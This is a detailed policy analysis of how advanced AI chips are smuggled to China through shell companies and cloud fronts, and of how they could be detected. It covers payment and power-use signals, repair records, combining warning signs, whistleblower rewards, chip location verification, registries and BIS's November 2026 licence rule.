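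Payments are among the most common warning signs in the American cases. Hao Global's owner received over $50 million in transfers that originated in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. ALX allegedly received about $1 million from a Chinese company that was not a declared recipient of its goods. The firm advises banks to look for payers who do not match the parties on the shipping documents, and for new companies that start making large international payments soon after a rule changes.

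American banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. In November 2023, it and BIS issued a joint notice giving banks a common keyword for reports of suspected export evasion anywhere in the world, so that analysts could find them. The notice covers controlled goods in general, not just AI chips. Chung argues that the Treasury's financial intelligence would give BIS early warning if officials used it in licence reviews. Before November 2026, sales to Malaysia or Singapore usually had no licence review, so officials could not have used the intelligence this way for most of them.

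It is unclear whether a bank report started any of the eight cases. Prosecutors tend to describe payments as proof of what the accused did, and investigators can collect bank records long after they become suspicious.

Payments are much less useful for detecting a cloud front. A Singaporean company that lawfully rents chips to Chinese customers should receive a lot of money from China, and a front would claim to be doing the same. An investigator would have to look at the timing and size of the payments. Rent tends to arrive in regular amounts, whereas money for a purchase arrives just before an order and roughly matches its price. But a lawful cloud company may also receive money this way, because a large customer may pay in advance to help a young company buy hardware.

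### Space, power and the electricity bill

BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre where the chips will go. The statement should confirm that the buyer is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS also recommends that the seller or an independent auditor visit the site.

That statement is a good test of a shell company, which needs somebody else to sign it, but a cloud front that operates its own data centre signs for itself. Many cloud companies rent space in another firm's building (colocation), and the landlord can say how much space and power the tenant has. But the seller has to ask the landlord directly. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used false leases to make the buyer's space look sufficient.

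Colocation contracts usually state the power supply in kilowatts, so the power a company rents can be compared with the power its chips would need. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. Grunewald and Aird's imagined front company buys 8,000 chips a year, enough for 1,000 servers that need about 10 megawatts before cooling. It keeps only 1,600 of the chips, which need about 2 megawatts. If the front company had rented 2 megawatts, anyone with both the contract and the sales ledger could see that this was enough for only about a fifth of the servers.

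A front company could pay for capacity it never used. At an illustrative $120 per kilowatt a month, 8 idle megawatts would cost about $11.5 million a year, or $1,800 for each chip sent to China. Grunewald and Aird estimate the front's entire overhead at only $580 a chip. Smugglers could still make a profit after paying the extra $1,800, so checking power use would raise their costs but not stop them.

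The electricity meter would still show the difference. A single low reading means little, because the company may have few customers or may still be installing its machines. Low consumption is harder to explain if it stays near 2 megawatts for a year while the company keeps ordering thousands of chips.

A cloud company's billing records allow a similar check. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors examine providers' billing and allocation records to see how much computing each customer receives. Auditors could also use these records to look for missing chips. Running all year, 8,000 chips would supply 70 million chip-hours, while 1,600 would supply only 14 million. If a company that should have 8,000 chips never sells more than 14 million chip-hours a year, either it has too few customers or some of the chips are missing. As with electricity, the comparison is weakest for a start-up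 in its first months.

BIS tells sellers to check data centres of 10 megawatts or more more closely, because a site that size could train AI models for Chinese companies. The hypothetical front company would need about 10 megawatts if it installed all the chips it bought. The ratio of power used to chips purchased is more useful for finding missing chips than the size of the site, but BIS's guidance doesn't include it.

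None of the eight cases is publicly known to have been exposed by an electricity reading. In the nearest example, officials reportedly noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres could hold.

### Imports without an inventory

Comparing imports with installed chips is the most direct test for a cloud front, but BIS usually has data only on the imports. It can see American export filings, which are not public, and the quantities and buyers named in licence applications. These records show what a company has received over time but not, Avellar and Grunewald note, what it holds today. BIS's record-keeping rules do not require ordinary buyers to keep inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance under a special programme must keep such logs and report twice a year.

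Foreign customs data can fill part of the gap. Reporters used Malaysian and Indonesian records to total Megaspeed's imports, though the dispute over its chips shows that double counting and machines in storage can make such totals hard to interpret. Even so, a BIS analyst with the same records would have known which company to visit.

The licensing rule of November 2026 improves the first half of the comparison. Licence applications and exporters' reports on sales to American-owned groups will give BIS declared quantities for routes where it used to rely on information from sellers and the press.

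Grunewald and Fist would go further and require exporters and owners to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. They think BIS could do this under its existing powers. It would give BIS a current list of who is supposed to have the chips, which export filings and customs data cannot provide. Smugglers would not report their shipments to China, but they would still be listed as the owners of chips they could no longer show to an inspector.

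### The repairs nobody asks for

Owners normally want broken chips replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which found that staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. They use the figure to show that owners could easily remove a few chips for inspection, but it also roughly indicates how many replacements an honest buyer should need.

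| Chips in use | Replacements expected in a year | Chance that an honest buyer needs none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 8,000 | 36 | Practically nil |

The last column assumes that chips fail independently. Most honest owners of 100 chips would need no replacements in a given year, so Nvidia could not identify a shell company of that size by its lack of replacement requests. A front that claims to run 8,000 chips should need about 36 replacements a year. If it has only 1,600, it will need about seven, a shortfall too large to be due to chance.

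This makes repair requests one of the few signs that work better for detecting a large front company than a shell company. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so the owners of smuggled chips cannot simply file the missing requests themselves. An honest company may also make few requests if it keeps spare parts, hires an outside repair firm or leaves many of its machines idle. The replacement rate comes from a single fleet that lost about five chips a year, and a company that runs its chips harder may lose more.

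Investigators could also look for repair requests that come from a different country than the one where the server was sold. If someone in Shanghai asks for help with a server sold in Malaysia, the manufacturer can match its serial number to the original buyer. Gigabyte made this kind of match for the server found in Shanghai. No public case is known to have started with a repair record, whether an unusual request or an absence of requests.

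### Sellers and prices in China

Anyone can search for banned chips on Chinese websites. Grunewald and Fist looked at three online marketplaces and found 132 listings from sellers inside China. Where sellers said how many chips they had, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400. The implied total was around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same batch, and some may have nothing to sell. If three brokers had listed each batch, the real stock would have been about 33,000. An H100 on sale in China is much better evidence of smuggling than an A100. A seller may have imported an A100 legally before October 2022, but Nvidia launched the H100 in March 2023, when the controls were already in force.

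Prices and delivery times indicate how hard it is to smuggle chips. If enforcement were effective, buyers in China should pay a large premium and wait a long time. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips did not cost substantially more than legal ones in the United States, and that delivery took weeks, not months. Prices varied between deals. One reported order of 2,400 H100s in servers cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, compared with about $35,000 a chip in the order that Earthmade's owner allegedly placed in January 2024.

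A premium can rise because BIS is catching more smugglers, but also because Chinese demand has grown or Nvidia is short of chips worldwide. A falling premium is just as ambiguous, since buyers may have lost interest in an old model or obtained a better one.

Regulators could watch resale prices to judge whether their measures are working, but prices would not identify a supplier or help them choose which data centre to visit. Many listings include photographs of the goods, which may be more useful because a legible serial number would let the manufacturer find the original buyer.

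### Adding the signs together

Even a good warning sign produces many false alarms when smugglers are rare. Suppose that Nvidia and the server makers have 1,000 large buyers, of which 10 are fronts for smugglers. If a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of the fronts and 5 per cent of the honest companies, it flags eight fronts and about 50 honest buyers. A flagged company then has only a 14 per cent chance of being a front.

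A second sign that is just as accurate, and independent of the first, changes the picture:

| Signs that a buyer shows | Fronts flagged, out of 10 | Honest buyers flagged, out of 990 | Chance that a flagged buyer is a front |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Two | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Three | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Each sign is 16 times as common among fronts as among honest buyers (80 divided by 5), so each one multiplies the odds that a buyer is a front by 16. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 16 to 99 after one sign, 256 to 99 after two, and 4,096 to 99 after three.

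An agency that waited for all three signs could be nearly certain a buyer was a front, but it would miss about half of the fronts. If it inspected every buyer with at least two signs, it would visit about 16 companies, nine of them fronts. That is a sensible way to choose inspections but a poor basis for cutting a company off, since the other seven would be honest.

These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The result depends heavily on how common fronts are. If only one buyer in 1,000 were a front, the three percentages would fall to about 2, 20 and 80. The result also depends on how well the sign separates fronts from honest buyers. If all 10 fronts and 600 of the 990 honest buyers had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, that sign would raise the chance that a buyer was a front from 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent, which would hardly justify following up.

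#### When the signs overlap

The calculation assumes that an honest company showing one sign is no more likely than other honest companies to show another. In practice, the signs often share a cause. A company founded in 2023 is likely to have no purchasing history and a thin website, so a compliance officer who treats the founding date, the missing history and the website as three separate red flags is counting the company's newness three times.

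The next table keeps the signs independent among fronts but lets them overlap among honest companies.

| Share of flagged honest buyers that also show the next sign | Chance of being a front after two signs | Chance after three signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 72% | 98% |
| 20% | 39% | 72% |
| 50% | 21% | 29% |

With an overlap of 50 per cent, three signs together mean less than two independent ones.

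Even combined, physical signs can wrongly implicate an honest company. If a cloud company's new data centre opens a year late, its servers stay in boxes, so it uses little electricity, asks for few repairs and sells few hours of computing. From a distance, it looks the same as a company that has sent its chips to China. BIS may have faced this difficulty when its officer saw boxed hardware at Megaspeed in September 2024. Investigators could tell the two apart by opening the boxes and checking later whether the machines had gone into service.

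Several signs can also point to the same front companies. If two careful fronts out of ten hide every sign and the other eight show all of them, more checks of the same kind will never find those two. An agency would do better to add a different kind of source, such as an employee who has watched the servers leave.

### Tips, rewards and intelligence

A witness can tell investigators where a particular shipment went, which records do not show. In May 2025 BIS agents "received information" that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse, The Wire China reports. Two days later an undercover agent was talking to the workers, and soon afterwards agents removed the chips. It is not clear who tipped them off. BIS had detained one of Hao Global's shipments in February, and the company's owner switched to the warehouses after that. The tip may have led agents to the new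 route.

The Singapore fraud case also began with a tip, which was anonymous. Rivals and journalists may also be well placed to provide tips. A competitor can tell when a small firm is buying more chips than it could plausibly rent out, but also has a commercial reason to accuse it. None of the eight cases is publicly known to have started with a rival's complaint.

Outsiders can correctly identify a violation after many of the chips have shipped. TechInsights, a research firm that takes electronics apart, found that a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation to US authorities. By that time, according to Lawfare, millions of chips had gone to China. An employee who knew of the orders could have reported them much sooner.

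#### Paying for information

People can already report violations to BIS, but BIS has no reward programme of its own. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create one. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had sent its own version to the full House on April 22 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). In June the Senate's bill was still pending in the House.

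Under the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, an informant would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties BIS collected if the information was original and led to a qualifying enforcement action. The bill would also protect people who come forward, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). In July 2025 an American maker of chip-design software agreed to pay a $95 million administrative penalty for exports to a blacklisted Chinese company. An informant in a case of that size could earn between $9.5 million and $28.5 million under the bill.

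The model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, credits that programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. Grunewald and Fist put the total at $7 billion to $22 billion since 2011. By either estimate, a much less successful version could pay for itself.

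But the commission mostly deals with companies and people whose money American courts can reach. A share of a penalty is worth nothing if BIS cannot collect the penalty, and a Malaysian shell company may have no assets left when it is fined. The programme would so appeal most to insiders at solvent American companies, such as server makers and distributors. That is useful because prosecutors allege that insiders helped the buyers in both the Super Micro and the Taiwanese cases, and those insiders' colleagues may have noticed. American law could do little to protect the job of a technician at a front in Thailand, and he would have less to gain unless his information also exposed a rich seller that had ignored red flags.

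Rewards would also attract weak and malicious tips, which BIS staff would have to read. Grunewald and Fist suggest letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can in cases of fraud against the government. Informants could then act when BIS was too busy to do so, but honest sellers might have to defend themselves against weak cases.

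#### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence that a subpoena can't obtain. Intercepted messages may reveal which Chinese company is expecting servers, and from whom. Satellite images may show that a declared data centre has no cooling plant, or that its site is an empty field. These sources would work against a cloud front as well as a shell company, because they don't depend on records that the front controls.

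Chung wants the intelligence agencies to lend staff to BIS. He says the White House's AI plan of July 2025 already calls for the agencies and BIS to work together but lacks detail on how. Like Grunewald and Fist, he wants export enforcement to rank higher in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the classified list of what the agencies should collect. Until it does, he expects the agencies to treat chip smuggling as a secondary task.

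A legal worry also makes the agencies cautious. The US government has long barred itself from spying on foreign companies to benefit American ones, and information about who is buying Nvidia's chips could be commercially valuable. Chung thinks the agencies can manage the line between such spying and legitimate work on foreign technology, but says that officials need clearer guidance on where it lies. American companies, meanwhile, fear that spies will read the confidential data they give to BIS. Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports separate from the intelligence work so that sellers keep volunteering information.

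Agencies may be unwilling to let prosecutors show secret sources to a jury. BIS needs less evidence to send an inspector or an "is informed" letter than a jury needs to convict. It could also share the intelligence with exporters after removing the sources. For instance, Chung suggests warning exporters about new smuggling routes or how shell companies tend to be named, which would help sellers recognise a suspicious order before shipping any chips.

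## Chip location checks and the 2026 licence rule

Investigators have mostly traced chips through invoices, customs records and tips. Location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near the place its owner declares, would give them more direct evidence, but it is still mostly a proposal. A licence requirement would help at an earlier stage, because the seller must tell BIS who the buyer is before shipping. BIS extended its licence requirement to five more countries in November 2026, too recently to measure the effect.

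### What a fast reply proves

Location verification usually works by timing a chip's reply to a message. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

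Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone out and come back in that time, so the chip is at most

200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km away

A signed reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. Relaying the message to a more distant chip does not get around this limit, because the extra distance delays the reply. Someone faking a chip's location would need the chip's key or control of the landmark.

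Whether 1,000 km is close enough depends on the location of the landmark. The distances below are approximate straight lines.

| Landmark in | Nearest part of China | Fastest possible reply from there |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,900 km | 19 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 milliseconds |

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, that easily rules out its being in China. The same reply time to a server in Bangkok does not quite rule it out, because the chip could be just inside Yunnan. For a server in Hanoi, the limit would have to be close to one millisecond to rule out China.

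A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away. Cables seldom run straight, and routers and busy computers add delay, so a chip at its declared location 500 km away may take 15 milliseconds to reply instead of five. If the verifier raises the time limit so that this chip passes, chips that are farther away can pass too. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond allowed could hide about 100 km of extra fibre. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries, so that chips at their declared locations have one close by and the limit can stay low.

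The check should be cheap, although published figures differ. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same underlying study but puts setup and maintenance together at under $1 million over several years. The highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is about 0.01 per cent of Nvidia's data centre sales in the year to January 2025.

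A chip's location does not show who is using it, so a server in Johor would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

### Chips that never reply

A chip can reply to a location check only if it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check cannot follow chips through shipping and storage, and a data centre in China could permanently keep its chips from connecting to the landmarks. In practice, the sign of smuggling would be a chip that doesn't reply, so the value of the check depends on what happens after a missed reply.

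Suppose that every sale gives the buyer 90 days to bring the chips online, and that BIS questions any buyer who misses the deadline. The cloud front that Grunewald and Aird imagined, which sends about 530 chips a month to China, would have sent about 1,600 before BIS first questioned it. If BIS then needed another month to stop deliveries, the total would be about 2,100, compared with 19,200 for a front that ran unnoticed for three years.

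The deadline would also catch honest companies whose data centres opened late, so a missed deadline should lead to an inspection before any penalty.

A shell company would have sent all of its 100 or so chips to China well before the 90 days were up, and there might be nobody left at the company to answer BIS's question. The lack of a response would still be useful to a distributor, who could see that several small customers had never switched on any chips. But the organisers could have a new shell company ready within days, so the deadline would mainly shorten the time each company operates rather than stop the trade.

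### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of the location check for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's fleet-management software is voluntary, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can disable or remove it.

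A front company could install such software on the 1,600 chips it kept and leave it off the 6,400 it sent away. Its data centre would look in order to anyone who saw only the replies. To notice the missing chips, Nvidia would have to compare the chips that reply with those it sold to that customer, including those sold through server makers. The software gives honest companies an easy way to answer suspicions, which may be reason enough to install it.

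The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would order the Secretary of Commerce to require location verification on exported advanced chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. That wording would allow timing checks but not require them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald still described it as proposed legislation in their September paper.

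Their paper rates timing checks as highly effective and not invasive, but they do not expect any single method to be impossible to evade. They would use timing checks first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. I think that is the right approach, because timing checks are good at clearing chips that reply quickly, which would leave inspectors free to concentrate on the rest.

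### A radio inside the chip

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a stricter system that would stop a chip from working if it failed its location checks. The processor's package would include a 5G radio, and a licensed carrier would run a small private 5G network at each approved data centre. The timing signal would then bypass the owner's computers and the public internet, where most of the unpredictable delay arises.

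In the simulations, the slack in reply times fell to 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide about 260 km of fibre. The system rejected every attempt to relay messages to a chip 300 km away. On ordinary 5G, it reliably rejected relays only when the chip was at least 2,000 km away.

Each successful check would give the chip a short "lease" to keep computing. A chip that missed a check would pause until it passed another, and one that missed nine or more of its last 1,000 would trigger an alarm. If a compliant chip misses one check in 1,000 by chance, its probability of triggering a false alarm is about one in a million per 1,000 checks. A fleet of a million chips would therefore produce about one false alarm for every 1,000 checks each chip undergoes.

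This would affect demand for smuggled chips as well as the chance of noticing the smuggling. A shell company could still ship its chips within days, but they would stop working in China, so few people would want them. A cloud front would have the same problem with the 80 per cent of its chips that it sent away.

These results come from simulations of one device on an otherwise empty network, and the researchers have not tested how one network would handle the hundreds or thousands of chips in a real data centre. Nvidia would have to redesign its chips to include the radio, and the hundreds of thousands of controlled chips probably already in China would keep working without it.

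### A list of owners, and asking for a chip back

Location checks and inspections both need a record of where each chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. This looks feasible because very few factories make advanced chips and each chip can have a serial number from the start. Ansari rates registries as possible in the near term, and says they would need engineering work but no fundamental research.

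Keeping the registry accurate would be harder. When a company in Malaysia sells a server to another company in Malaysia, BIS learns the new owner's name only if one of them reports it. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some foreign governments and re-exporters may not cooperate. A smuggler could also register a false owner, so the registry needs some way to check its entries.

One suggested test is to have owners hand in chips for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff there would check that it was genuine and return it. BIS could lend the owner a spare chip in the meantime. Unlike a timing check, this works for chips that are switched off or still in a box.

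Suppose BIS asked for one in every 1,000 registered chips each year. It would ask for about six of the cloud front's 6,400 missing chips, with an over 99 per cent chance of asking for at least one. In the shell-company scenario, the 6,400 missing chips are spread across about 64 shells. BIS would again ask for about six, but this would expose only about six companies, and each shell would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year without a request.

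Random returns would therefore work very well against a large front company but poorly against any one shell company. BIS could ask small, new buyers to return a larger share of their chips, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the first programme to a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

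### Certified distributors and tracked shipments

Harithas's CSIS report focuses on the journey from seller to buyer. He wants the US government to certify chip distributors and make them use approved shipping companies. Goods would be tagged at the point of sale, and digital waybills would replace paper documents, which are easier to forge. If a shipment didn't arrive within a set time, the shipping company would have to tell BIS, which could send someone to investigate.

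This would help most against smugglers whose goods never reach the declared buyer. Noticing a diversion would then take roughly the time allowed for delivery plus the time the shipping company took to report. Harithas also proposes regional units of BIS staff and local customs officers, so that someone nearby could follow up on the report.

Tracking normally ends when the buyer signs for the goods. A cloud front would receive its servers at a real data centre and send most of them on later, so the waybill would be accurate. Even a shell company could pass the test by taking delivery at a rented warehouse. To detect either scheme, the programme would need to keep tracking the chips after delivery, which would make it similar to the registry.

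Certification also has a gap on the seller side. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few major distributors that usually sell to a much larger and more scattered group of resellers. Certifying the distributors would be manageable, but many shell companies would buy only from resellers. If the programme covered resellers as well, small honest firms would have to pay for certification, and some would probably leave the business.

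### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments, and the agency may change it in response. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

The provision most relevant to smuggling requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

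Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences for chips destined for them, provided that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips meets the reporting requirements. BIS will therefore have a record of these sales but will not approve or reject them in advance. An American headquarters gives little assurance that a company is honest, since American companies exported the chips in four of the eight documented cases. The value of the exception will depend on whether anyone checks the reports.

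The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites that operate as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they may face export restrictions. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

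Sellers and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing, and that BIS could put companies involved on the Entity List.

### How the rule would affect the two schemes

A shell company in Malaysia could once buy AI chips from any willing distributor. Now the distributor needs a licence to sell to it, even if the chips are already in Malaysia, and BIS can check the company's age, owners and address before the sale. If a licensing officer becomes suspicious then, the scheme is noticed before the company receives any chips.

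That depends on somebody examining the applications carefully. The shell-company scenario would produce at least 64 false applications a year, each for a modest number of chips, and they would be mixed in with many honest ones. Even so, the organisers would have to deceive BIS as well as a distributor, and each false application would leave evidence for prosecutors.

The cloud front can get through the application stage more easily, because it can show BIS a real data centre with real customers. Against this front, the licence is most useful after approval. BIS can make an inventory, location checks and short-notice visits conditions of the sale, and it can ask what happened to the last shipment whenever the front applies again. The front would need several thousand more chips every year, so it could not pass one check and disappear.

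Its cover story would also become riskier. If the front rented all of its remaining 1,600 H100s to Chinese companies, it would supply more than twice the threshold and need a licence for that too. It could stay below the threshold by finding other customers, but then it could no longer point to a large Chinese rental business to explain its money and orders.

The rule is weakest on chips delivered before November 19, 2026. A company that already has H100s in Malaysia and intends to smuggle them will not apply for permission, so BIS would still have to find the company through sales records or a tip.

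### Objections from host countries and industry

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for not publishing evidence about each country or showing how much licences would help compared with better enforcement of existing rules. The criticism is fair. Public cases give some reason to include Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, but none of the eight documented cases involves Brazil. BIS may have classified evidence, and publishing it could alert suspects, but BIS could still say how it will judge whether the rule is working.

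Politics may have affected the timing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Commerce Department was scrambling to show it was cracking down after the smuggling stories. A rule written under such pressure can still be sensible, but it may need correcting once companies try to follow it.

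Host governments have been cautious about the rule and have not openly opposed it. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was discussing the details with Washington and asking companies how the rule would affect them. Indonesia was asking industry how the rule was likely to affect investment. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would examine data centres more closely. Malaysia had already begun checking whether imported chips had left the country.

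Their help could shorten investigations considerably. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, which American agents could not have done themselves. Ang reports that the officials found unused server racks with GPUs missing, which suggested that the chips had never been installed there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the empty racks do not show where the chips went. The threat of trade penalties may encourage more such cooperation, or it may make it politically harder for a government to be seen helping.

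Exporters worry about paperwork and delay. A week before BIS released the rule, Powers (2026) warned in *Mind the Gap* that BIS was stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and set out steps to keep the burden manageable. If a server is useful for five years, an honest buyer who waits two months for a licence loses about 3 per cent of that time, or roughly $1,200 for a $35,000 chip. That is twice what Grunewald and Aird thought it would cost a front company to smuggle one. Quick decisions for buyers with a clean inspection record would reduce the cost while keeping the licence requirement.

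Location checks raise different objections. A log of chips' replies to landmarks shows how many chips a company runs and when it adds more, though not what they are computing. Competitors would like this information, and foreign customers may not want Nvidia or the US government to have it. An independent body could run the landmarks and tell BIS only which chips had failed the check.

Security is a harder problem. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued against building kill switches or back doors into chips, because hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier to ask whether the H20 had such features. Nvidia could lose sales if customers believed the US government could turn off their computers.

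A timing check only needs the chip to sign a message, which recent Nvidia chips can already do. It does not need a kill switch, though the added software could still contain flaws. The objection applies much more strongly to the 5G system, which works by stopping chips that fail its check. Ansari considers this remote control technically possible with more research but politically speculative, because many governments would not accept another country having the power to disable their computers. I would therefore keep the two proposals apart in legislation, so that opposition to remote shutdown does not block a simple location check.

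### When smugglers move to another country

Because the rule names only five countries, smugglers have a reason to route chips through others. TechNode Global described a draft in July 2025 that covered Malaysia and Thailand, and the rule that BIS issued 16 months later added Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule does not name India or Japan, although C4ADS found diverted shipments through India, and eight of the servers in the Taiwanese case allegedly went through Japan and Hong Kong.

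How much this matters depends on whether BIS or the smugglers can move faster. The following estimates favour BIS by assuming that a licence requirement closes a route completely, and that smugglers look for a new country only after that happens. If BIS takes 16 months to add each new country, a shell-company network that needs one month to move would be shipping 94 per cent of the time, and a cloud front that needs a year to build another data centre would be shipping 57 per cent of the time. If the Secretary of Commerce used the new power to add a country within three months, those figures would fall to 75 and 20 per cent.

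The country list should therefore be more effective against fronts than against shells, and it will be much more effective if BIS updates it quickly. A front also has fewer countries to choose from, because it needs one where a new 10-megawatt data centre would not itself attract attention.

A chip registry or location check avoids this weakness because it applies wherever the chip goes, as does the new rule on supplying computing power to Chinese companies. Smugglers could still look for countries with few landmarks or unhelpful governments, but leaving Malaysia would not remove them from the registry's list of owners.

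### Are hardware controls futile?

Some researchers think better enforcement would achieve little because Chinese companies adapt to whatever hardware they can get. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues this using public code and documents from Tencent, a Chinese technology company. In November 2024, Tencent released a large language model trained on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip. According to the paper, the model matched leading openly available models on several tests.

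Tencent got more performance from the H20 by running only part of the model at a time, using lower-precision arithmetic, and spreading the model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues add that Chinese companies can stockpile chips before a ban, smuggle them afterwards, or rent them abroad. They expect manufacturers to keep designing chips just below each new limit. They recommend that the US government identify the uses of AI that endanger the public and regularly test how well Chinese systems perform them.

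The example shows that a company can train a good model without the best chips, but Gupta and colleagues overstate how close the weaker chip was to the best when they describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance. On BIS's measure, the H20 scores about 2,400, or 15 per cent of the H100's 15,800, so matching the raw arithmetic speed of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s. American companies can also use the same efficient methods on better chips.

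Smugglers' customers have continued to value hardware highly despite advances in software. Buyers in China paid as much as $50,000 for an H100 in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled in 2025. Given that demand, Gupta and colleagues have good reason to expect new routes whenever BIS closes one. The demand also means that stopping a front company after a few months would deprive its customers of chips they evidently find hard to replace.
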